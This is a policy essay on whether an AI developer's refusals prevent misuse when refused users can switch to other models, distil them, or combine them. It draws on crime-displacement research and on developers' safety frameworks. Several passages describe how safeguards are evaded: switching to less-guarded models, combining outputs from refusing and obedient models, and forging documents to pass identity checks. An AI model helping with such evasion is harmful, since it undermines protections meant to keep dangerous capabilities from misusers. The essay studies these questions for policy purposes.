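Criminologists have for decades studied a similar question, whether offenders move to another target when the police or a landlord makes one harder to attack. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Of the 574 observations in these evaluations, 26% showed displacement, meaning that crime had moved. Another 27% showed diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell outside the protected area or among other targets.

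These percentages describe how often researchers saw displacement, not how many offenders moved, so they don't imply that d is 0.26. The more relevant result comes from 13 studies that allowed an overall assessment. When crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

A thwarted burglar and a person whose harmful request is refused by an AI model both have to decide whether another opportunity is worth the effort. But a burglar who moves may need to learn a new neighbourhood, while a person with two chatbot accounts can paste the same request into the second. Evaluations of crime prevention also tend to look for displacement nearby and may miss offenders who go farther away. Studies of AI misuse could similarly miss people who switch to a model on a private computer that nobody monitors. Diffusion of benefits might also occur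 with AI, if a refusal leads people to assume that every chatbot will refuse or report them.

British suicide statistics offer a test with a much more serious outcome. In the early 1960s the gas supplied to British homes contained carbon monoxide, and it accounted for over 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then gradually changed to a supply without it. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, traced the results:

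| England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides by domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 |
| Suicides by all other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 |

Gas suicides fell by 2,345, while suicides by other methods rose by 324. If the whole increase came from people who would otherwise have used gas, it offset about 14% of the fall in gas suicides. The true share could be higher or lower, because other influences on suicide also changed over those twelve years. Total suicides still fell by more than a third, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries. Many people did not switch to another method when gas became unavailable, although observers often assume that suicide is inevitable.

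This supports the idea that some harmful acts depend on an easy opportunity at a particular moment. That may be true of an angry teenager who asks a chatbot for help with violence, but it applies poorly to a criminal business that will keep trying. The British change also affected nearly every home, whereas one developer's refusal leaves other, very similar models available. The closest equivalent would be for all the leading developers to refuse at once.

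Studies of online communities come closer to the case of a single company. In 2015 Reddit, a network of discussion forums, closed several forums for harassment. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to compare users of two of them, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, with similar users of other forums. More of the affected accounts than expected became inactive. The users who remained cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and hate speech did not increase significantly in the forums they moved to.

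The study couldn't determine what the people who left Reddit did elsewhere, and developers' threat reports have the same limitation. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) filled part of this gap by following two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, from Reddit to websites they set up themselves. Both new sites had fewer active users, newcomers and posts, but members of the r/The_Donald community showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before.

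Like Reddit users, some misusers of AI will probably not switch when the alternative is less familiar. All else being equal, though, refused misusers should switch more readily than forum members. Moving to a new forum is less worthwhile when other members stay behind, whereas a model works equally well however many people use it.

The growth in toxicity suggests that counting the people who switch can understate how much harm moves with them. Suppose one refused person in ten is a careful planner, and these planners would cause half of the harm. If all of them switch, along with a tenth of the others, only 19% of refused people switch, but they would cause 55% of the harm. A developer can then expect refusing to greatly reduce the number of people who try something harmful, but to do less to prevent the worst attacks.

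In the earlier example of 1,000 misusers, where the obedient model is somewhat less useful, the refusal reduces expected attacks from ten to about 4.0 if d is 0.14, as in the gas statistics, and to 6.6 if d is 0.95. The refusal still prevents about a third of the attacks when d is 0.95 because those who switch get less capable help. If the obedient model were equally useful, the refusal would prevent only about 0.3 attacks at that same d.

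### States and other large buyers

Unlike most individuals, a state agency can get around a refusal by buying enough chips for the largest open-weight models, paying engineers to modify them, and running them where no company can watch. For such an agency, d is close to 1, so a refusal is worth only the difference between hA and hB.

According to Anthropic, a consultant used Claude to design a platform for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across all of the country's mobile networks. The finished platform runs a local model on local machines, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but didn't affect the platform. An earlier refusal might have forced the service to hire more engineers or use a weaker model, so refusing early enough can hinder even a state.

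Claude was useful to other state-linked buyers who also had local models. A Chinese military researcher used it to build software for planning attacks on air defences, including targets in Taiwan, while running a self-hosted model on an internal network. The researcher used Claude despite having an alternative, which suggests that hA was still higher than hB for at least part of the work.

Large companies also compare safeguards. Zhipu AI tried to collect answers about computer attacks from Claude Fable to train its own models. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards. The weakest-link argument predicts this behaviour from a buyer with staff, money and a clear goal.

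A customer can also switch suppliers openly. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks.

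The dispute shows that a large buyer can find a willing supplier almost immediately, though the six months suggest that replacing a model already built into an organisation's work takes much longer than signing a new agreement. The dispute was more about contract terms than refusals trained into a model, and whether the disputed uses would have been misuse is a separate question.

OpenAI said its own agreement prohibited mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If those terms have the same effect in practice as the ones Anthropic wanted, the department changed suppliers without gaining the uses Anthropic had refused.

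## Independence: how a refusing model affects the obedient ones

When the Department of Defense stopped buying Claude, it could turn to a model that another company had already built. The independence premise, which treats obedient models as unaffected by what a refusing developer does, is false in at least two ways. Other companies train their models on a refusing model's answers, which makes those models more capable. Other developers may also copy the refusing model's safeguards, which makes obedient alternatives scarcer.

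### What distillation copies

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer collects a large set of questions, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to produce similar answers. This takes much less computing power than training an equally good model from scratch. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The most valuable outputs often include the reasoning the teacher writes out before its final answer, because a student trained on this reasoning can improve at tasks the questions didn't cover.

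A model distilled from a teacher model doesn't have to inherit the teacher's refusals. A developer that collects the teacher's solutions to programming problems will get few refusals, because such problems rarely provoke them, and can delete those few. The filters and account bans around the teacher can't carry over, because they aren't part of its answers. Anthropic states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models that other developers distil from it.

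Distilled models can still refuse requests, and what they refuse depends on what their own developers want. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as released refused undisguised requests about as often as Claude did. Distillation can even teach a model to avoid certain subjects. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

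### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI warned a US House committee that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to obtain training material from American models (Taipei Times, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Mahmood told Congress in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

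*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, citing 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes a former research dean at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, including SenseTime, and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

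In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build Kimi K3. US officials said Claude Fable 5 was one of the models Moonshot had distilled. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also cites researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

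Xian's dates don't settle the matter. Customers regained access to Fable around 1 July, after the US government lifted export controls on it, so the model had been available earlier, and Moonshot could have used other American models for months. But Anthropic's later account doesn't support the charge about Fable. In it, Anthropic describes Moonshot collecting answers mostly from Claude Opus, and mentions Fable as a target only in Zhipu's distillation case.

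On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called the claims groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

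The American developers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check their records. Still, four of them have made the same complaint, and Chinese developers probably did train on American models' answers at a large scale. How much ability their models gained is much less certain. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to this. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

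### Where the two sides disagree about distillation

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), the July letter in which companies argued that defenders need capable open-weight models, also defends distillation. It describes distillation as a widely used way to improve, evaluate and validate models, and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. It distinguishes this from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which it says targeted legal and commercial rules should address. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this defence the only surprising part of the letter. He counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which had complained about DeepSeek in February.

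Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a post Anthropic published the same month. He agreed that targeted rules were the right remedy and denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, but he called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation. In his view, distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal to it.

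The two sides therefore agree that distillation is a legitimate technique and that some ways of obtaining the answers are not legitimate. They disagree mainly about how serious the problem is. The legal question hardly affects total misuse, because a student model gives a misuser the same help whether its developer obtained the training data lawfully or through fake accounts.

Amodei's estimate matters more. If he is right, obedient models trail the best ones by only a few months partly because they have been trained on the outputs of closed models, so the adequacy premise is stronger partly because of the refusing models. But the estimate also helps his case for controls on chip sales, and Shen reports that some experts credit K3's own technical innovations.

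### How much depends on the alignment target

A developer's choice between an obedient model and a refusing one would probably not change this copying very much, because refusals can only prevent the copying of material that the model refuses to produce. If Anthropic had trained Claude to obey every request, Chinese developers would still have wanted and collected the same answers about programming and reasoning.

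Zhipu turned to less guarded models after Fable's safeguards got in its way, which shows that the blocked material has some value to a distiller. The weakest-link problem therefore applies to teacher models too. But nobody outside Zhipu can tell how much of GLM-5.3's skill at computer attacks came from distillation.

Even perfect refusals on dangerous subjects might not keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Anthropic found in its own research that a model trained on a frontier model's outputs, a process called distillation, can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or computer attacks even when those outputs contain little about either. This is because general reasoning ability, once copied, improves performance in both fields. Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, and the finding supports its case against distillation, but it also implies that Claude's refusals give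 only partial protection.

Restricting access seems to do more to prevent distillation. Anthropic had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Uren thinks the export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models.

With ordinary access restored, distillers benefit from a grey market that serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China. Resellers charge as little as a tenth of the official price, partly because they also sell logs of customers' conversations to companies that train models. Most customers presumably want help with ordinary work, which a refusing model provides as readily as an obedient one.

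The earlier formula can separate the two effects. Let hB be the expected harm per misuser with model B if A refuses, and hB′ the same quantity if A obeys. Let M be the number of misusers who would use B in either case. The harm that A's refusal removes is then

N(1 − j)[hA − d hB − (1 − d)h0] + M(hB′ − hB)

The first part is the earlier formula. The second is zero if B's developer can learn as much from a refusing A as from an obedient one, and positive if the developer would have learned more from an obedient A. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 misusers, with M = 500 and invented values for B.

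| What B gains from A | hB | hB′ | Attacks the refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.004 | 0.004 | 5.44 |
| The same from a refusing or an obedient A | 0.006 | 0.006 | 4.48 |
| More from an obedient A | 0.006 | 0.007 | 4.98 |

Distillation makes A's refusal less valuable, because the people A turns away can move to a better model. But it doesn't give A's developer a reason to make A obedient, because obedience would not stop the copying and might let B learn more. Distillation is a stronger argument against offering A at all, because when A's answers raise B's value from 0.004 to 0.006, the 500 people already using B carry out one more expected attack, even though A refuses.

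### Using two models together

A refusing model can also contribute to misuse without anyone copying it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that misusers can combine harmless-looking help from a strong refusing model with the output of a weaker obedient one. Something similar happened on the platform that gave virologists covert access to American models, though the scientists may have meant no harm. Anthropic reports that Claude still gave editorial help with the chikungunya project's research outputs after the operator began sending biology requests to more permissive models.

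In the formula, this raises the harm caused by people who switch, because they can use B and still use A for whatever it doesn't refuse. A's developer could prevent it only by refusing a lot of ordinary work or by identifying and banning these people.

Occasionally, a connection between models hinders misuse. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some of its customers' requests. Someone who switched from Claude to Kimi after a refusal might therefore have had Claude refuse the next request too.

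### Whether other developers follow

In the earlier example with two equally capable models, refusal by A alone prevented 0.16 expected attacks, while refusal by both prevented at least 5.12. Suppose B would otherwise certainly obey, and A's refusal creates a 5% chance that B's developer will make it refuse too. The expected benefit of A's refusal then rises from 0.16 attacks prevented to 0.41. When models are close substitutes, even a small chance of being copied can prevent more expected attacks than the refusal prevents directly.

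The best-documented example of AI companies imitating each other is their adoption of safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Many modelled theirs on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But this is only indirect evidence that refusing spreads, because companies with similar frameworks can still train models that refuse at very different rates.

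Safeguards against biological weapons are a closer test. Anthropic's include filters and limits on access, and Anthropic says that other companies have taken "analogous steps" with their advanced biology capabilities. It doesn't name them or say who acted first. CAISI found that American models were more guarded about biology than GLM-5.2, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

Either imitation or common pressure could produce this pattern. American developers answer to the same legislators and could all have noticed that their models were getting better at biology. Showing imitation would require evidence that a company changed its safeguards because a competitor had done so. Williams and Freund offer something close to that for the frameworks, but the public evidence on biological safeguards shows only that several companies ended up with similar ones.

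The two explanations also overlap. A law that draws on one company's framework puts pressure on every company it covers, so part of what looks like common pressure in 2026 may come from Anthropic's example in 2023. Such a law can reach developers who would not have followed that example voluntarily.

A leading developer's example can also weaken safeguards. Anthropic's filters show that a company can run strong protections and still sell a leading model, but Williams and Freund note that the company found the filters very laborious to build. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough, partly because competitors had not made the same commitment. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use this as an excuse to lower their own commitments.

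Competitors may also doubt a refusing developer's motives. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei denies this, but a company that believes the accusation has less reason to see Anthropic's safeguards as a standard worth meeting.

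### Customers lost and kept

Refusals might also strengthen an obedient model if they drive enough people to it, because its developer could use their fees and conversations to improve it. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its models to attract developers, then replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data.

The documented losses mostly involve unusual customers, such as the Department of Defense, Hugging Face during the attack on its servers, and the virologists' platform. Even that platform kept using Claude for other work. The grey market also shows that many people go to considerable trouble to use a refusing model, though its steep discounts make it hard to tell how much they would pay.

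Sales figures can't easily show the effect of refusals. Axios describes Kimi K3 as close to American models in performance at a fraction of the cost, so a business that leaves Claude for Kimi may be switching to save money. Few businesses need help with anything seriously harmful, so the larger commercial risk probably comes from mistakenly refusing legitimate work that resembles misuse.

Anthropic concedes that in highly technical fields a filter can't reliably detect a user's intent. It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such a programme could keep legitimate biologists as customers while the public version refuses the same requests. It would depend on identity checks, which grey-market intermediaries already evade. Uren reports that they forge documents and, when that fails, travel to low-income countries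 to recruit people to complete the checks in person.

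## Marginal-risk reasoning: does it justify obeying or releasing?

A developer's refusals may change very little if most of the people it refuses will get help elsewhere. To conclude that it might as well obey them, or publish its model's weights for anyone to modify, the developer also needs a premise about the downsides of refusing.

In the earlier case of two equally capable models, one developer's refusal alone prevents 0.16 expected attacks. If each attack does $50 million of damage, the refusal prevents $8 million in expected damage, so it makes sense if it costs the developer and its customers less than that.

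When a model refuses to help with serious harm, such as planning a bombing, no legitimate user directly loses anything. The drawbacks are mostly indirect. The developer has to build and run safeguards, and they sometimes block honest work, as Hugging Face's staff discovered. Publishing weights has much larger benefits than obeying such requests, including for research and privacy. Low marginal risk might therefore justify releasing a model without justifying training it to obey.

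Releasing weights is also permanent. While the other developer's model obeys, an obedient model adds only 0.16 expected attacks. If the other developer later makes its model refuse, the same obedient model adds 6.24. The first developer could then retrain its model if it had kept the weights closed, but it could not change copies that others had already downloaded. A release decision should therefore consider the alternatives misusers will have in later years as well as now.

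### The six-step framework

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it for open-weight models, one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open-weight models.
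3. Establish which defences already exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step can resolve a concern that remains after the second. For example, a spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess seven earlier studies, on threats ranging from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They argued that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk to society, but they didn't claim that those studies were wrong.

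Kapoor and colleagues then made preliminary assessments of two threats. They found that open-weight models added a considerable marginal risk of faked sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop and simpler AI tools, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000. But people could adapt open-weight models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then easily use the adapted models. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so it was no longer realistic to keep them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was still feasible to act against models tailored for this abuse and against the distribution of the images.

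The researchers found that open-weight models posed a low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. The researchers also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with an open-weight model.

The finding about images has held up, but the one about software flaws is out of date now that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits. Kapoor and colleagues had said their estimate would hold only if defenders kept better access to the best tools and more capable models did not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Early access through Project Glasswing helped with the first condition, at least for the companies selected. The second looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2024.

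They cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. The small 2025 laboratory trial also found no clear advantage.

The second and third steps describe a world with no open-weight models. Developers usually ask only how much risk one more model adds, given those already available. Suppose 20 similar image generators exist. Deleting one would prevent almost no abuse, but deleting all 20 might prevent a great deal. Each developer can correctly report that its own model's marginal risk is low, even if the marginal risk of all 20 together is high.

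Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, such as offering the same model only through an API, and they warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. They also say their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it has no method for weighing a release's benefits against its risks, leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, and doesn't bring about the coordination that some defences need.

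### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, came out four months before gpt-oss. Under the policy, releasing a model's weights could call for a new risk assessment, and testers were expected to fine-tune the model if outsiders could do the same. The malicious fine-tuning described earlier fits that approach.

The comparison with o3 supported an argument about absolute risk, since it put gpt-oss below the "High" capability level at which OpenAI requires special safeguards. A model that stays below that level in its most dangerous form is acceptable under OpenAI's policy regardless of what other companies have released.

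The comparison with other open-weight models supported the argument that gpt-oss would pose little marginal risk, because misusers could already get most of the same help from those models. OpenAI doesn't say how much each comparison counted towards its decision.

The two arguments would conflict if an open-weight model exceeded the High level and a competitor had already published an equally capable one. The absolute argument would then count against release, while the marginal argument would still favour it. OpenAI didn't face that conflict with gpt-oss, so its decision is a weak precedent for publishing a dangerous model on the grounds that equally capable ones are already available.

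Comparing capability also leaves out how many people will use a model. OpenAI's name and the model's modest hardware needs may have attracted people who would never have set up the alternatives. If some of them misused it, the release could have increased total misuse even if the model was no more capable than the best one already available.

### Anthropic's policy on marginal risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, effective 8 July) sets detailed rules for when the company may rely on marginal risk. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February was simpler because it applied regardless of what competitors did.

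Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on many developers, so if a careful one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

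This argument is about pauses and safeguards in general, including securing model weights and taking precautions against AI systems that sabotage their operators' work. Refusals are only one measure it could apply to, and Anthropic doesn't conclude that Claude should obey everyone.

The policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its protections against chemical and biological weapons belong to the first group. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its filters, access controls, jailbreak tests and security. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, it says it will apply equally strong or stronger protections to more kinds of use. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that these measures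 will always be good enough against attackers who keep adapting.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the reasoning that led it to drop its commitment to pause doesn't also lead it to drop these safeguards. A likely reason is that a pause withholds a model from everyone, while a filter on dangerous biology affects few customers.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is questionable because, although Anthropic can't remove those risks by itself, other developers or a government could. The definition treats competitors' behaviour as fixed, which is the independence premise again.

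The company can still rely on such an analysis, but it needs extra approval to do so. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report, then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board's members. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

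If Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, the report must also compare competitors' capabilities and safeguards with Anthropic's and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must then describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

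Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total. The company can still use low marginal risk as an excuse, which the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up as "you should see the other guy". The policy sets no limit on the absolute risk that the board and the trust may approve.

An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

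| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
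| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Because of the word "all" in the second row, this commitment no longer binds Anthropic if nine developers can show that they have contained the risk and a tenth can't. The weakest-link argument is about this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

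Conditional promises can still do some good. If a competitor is willing to accept strict safeguards only if Anthropic does, it has a reason to demonstrate its safeguards publicly. But these promises mostly concern models that automate research, and they add little to the refusals that limit misuse now.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's policy lets it reduce the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The clause drew criticism when the policy came out, according to Fortune (2025).

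Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause, because its advisers also consider the risk from other companies' deployments when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the policy as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the policy, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

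Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closer to the weakest-link argument. When reviewers decide whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable, they may consider what other public models can do and how well those models are protected. Google DeepMind reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. This clause doesn't require Google DeepMind's safeguards to remain stronger than those on other models. Reviewers may accept weight security that matches or exceeds that of similar models, or decide that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

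Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* calls for comparing each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, including other companies' models. Meta also uses test results and reported incidents from other models to help estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Meta published this version of the framework in April 2026, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as "more rigorous" than the previous one.

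One change in wording supports that description. Under the earlier version, which Wccftech quotes, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta could therefore have cleared a dangerous model because a competitor's model could enable the same attack. The new test is whether a model would "substantially contribute", which two similar models can both do, so it is harder for Meta to clear a model by pointing to a competitor's. How much harder depends on whether Meta's reviewers discount help that a misuser could have got elsewhere.

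| Developer | What competitors' conduct can affect | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The case for continuing despite high absolute risk | Board and trust must approve if the comparison is decisive |
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires | Must stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind | Whether remaining misuse risk is acceptable | Reviewers weigh it with other factors |
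| Meta | The models it uses for comparison and its estimate of remaining risk | Safeguards required if the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe |

These policies cover only the worst harms. OpenAI, for instance, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company could follow its policy and still decide how often its model refuses to help with fraud.

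### Small increments and the choice of baseline

Suppose each of five releases raises the risk of misuse by 10% compared with the risk just before it. If the risk starts at 100, it rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and then 161. Each developer can truthfully report a 10% increase, but together they have raised the risk by 61%. After eight such releases, the risk would be more than double its original level.

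A fixed baseline would reveal this. If developers agreed never to raise the risk more than 25% above its starting level, the first two releases would pass and the third would not. Existing policies use fixed baselines for some purposes. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help to that of tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Another company's release can't raise either threshold. But when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, its baseline includes other companies' current models, so that part changes as those companies release new ones.

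The increments don't always compound, because a release affects a misuser mainly by improving their best option. If five developers publish equally capable models on the same day, the first raises the risk by 10% and the other four add almost nothing. The 61% figure applies when each release is more useful to misusers than the last. That is closer to what happened after gpt-oss, since open-weight models kept improving.

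Developers also choose the baseline, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose a high one. The same open-weight model might look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, slightly worrying compared with today's average open-weight model, and harmless compared with today's best. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

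Someone has to choose a baseline, though, and a developer usually knows its own model best. Publishing the result under several baselines would make selective comparison harder, and having outsiders choose the baseline would be better still. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers need to argue for their systems' safety and which arguments are adequate. It currently requires external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for a review.

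Developers can also use each other's models to justify their own releases. Developer A says that its release hardly matters because Developer B's model exists, and B says the same about A's. Both are right that withholding one model alone would change little, but this doesn't show that the risk is unavoidable, because it might fall if both withheld their models.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its competitor would partly prevent this. Two developers can't each have stronger safeguards than the other, so if both followed the rule, they couldn't keep citing each other's reductions to justify their own. But a careless third developer could still lead both to weaken their safeguards. Suppose safeguards on three equally capable models score 90, 85 and 20 out of 100. The first two developers could both cite the third and drop to 21 while remaining more protective than it.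 Preventing those reductions would then depend on OpenAI's other condition, that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk, and each developer could argue that its own reduction met this condition because the weakest model was already available.

### The cost of acting alone

Anthropic's collective action argument is a serious reply to these objections. A developer that stops while others continue gives up revenue it could spend on researchers and computing power. It may also lose influence over laws and industry standards. If its customers move to a less careful company, it takes these losses without making anyone safer.

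This argument is much stronger against pausing than against refusing to help with weapons, because a developer gives up far more by pausing. A company that pauses for a long time could lose its place among the leaders, while one that refuses to help with weapons can keep selling the rest of what its model does.

It also assumes that the developer would use its continued influence to reduce risk, which outsiders can't easily verify. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its competitors can make the same claim. Anthropic's requirement to report its efforts to encourage regulation gives readers something to check, though it is easier to document efforts than results.

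OpenAI's recent conduct shows that a leading company can exercise some restraint and remain competitive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company concedes that its new requirements slow releases, but it still introduced another model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. These delays were short and voluntary, so they are weak evidence of how much a company would lose by pausing for a long time while competitors kept going.

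Sometimes restraint does more harm than good. If a company could keep its safety researchers only by publishing a model that adds almost nothing to what misusers can already download, publishing it might be the better choice. That reasoning doesn't support training the model to obey requests for serious harm, unless the company's survival somehow depended on that obedience.

### Responsibility for harm that would happen anyway

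Apart from what a refusal achieves, people may think it wrong to help an attacker even if the attack would happen without their help. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), where he discusses two excuses that people often confuse. One is that a person's contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that someone else will do the same thing anyway.

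Against the first excuse, Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people and each take one villager's lunch. They later have doubts about this, so on the next raid each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. No villager would notice the loss caused by any one bandit, but everyone still goes hungry. Glover argues that if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it. Likewise, a developer whose release adds a small risk is responsible for a small harm rather than none.

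Dividing the harm doesn't answer the second excuse, because if another bandit would take any bean the first one left, leaving it would feed nobody. For such cases, Glover considers a principle from the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me. A developer that followed it would refuse to help with an attack even if another model would certainly help. Glover gives great weight to consequences and is reluctant to treat the principle as absolute, since someone who follows it may avoid taking part in harm while others suffer more.

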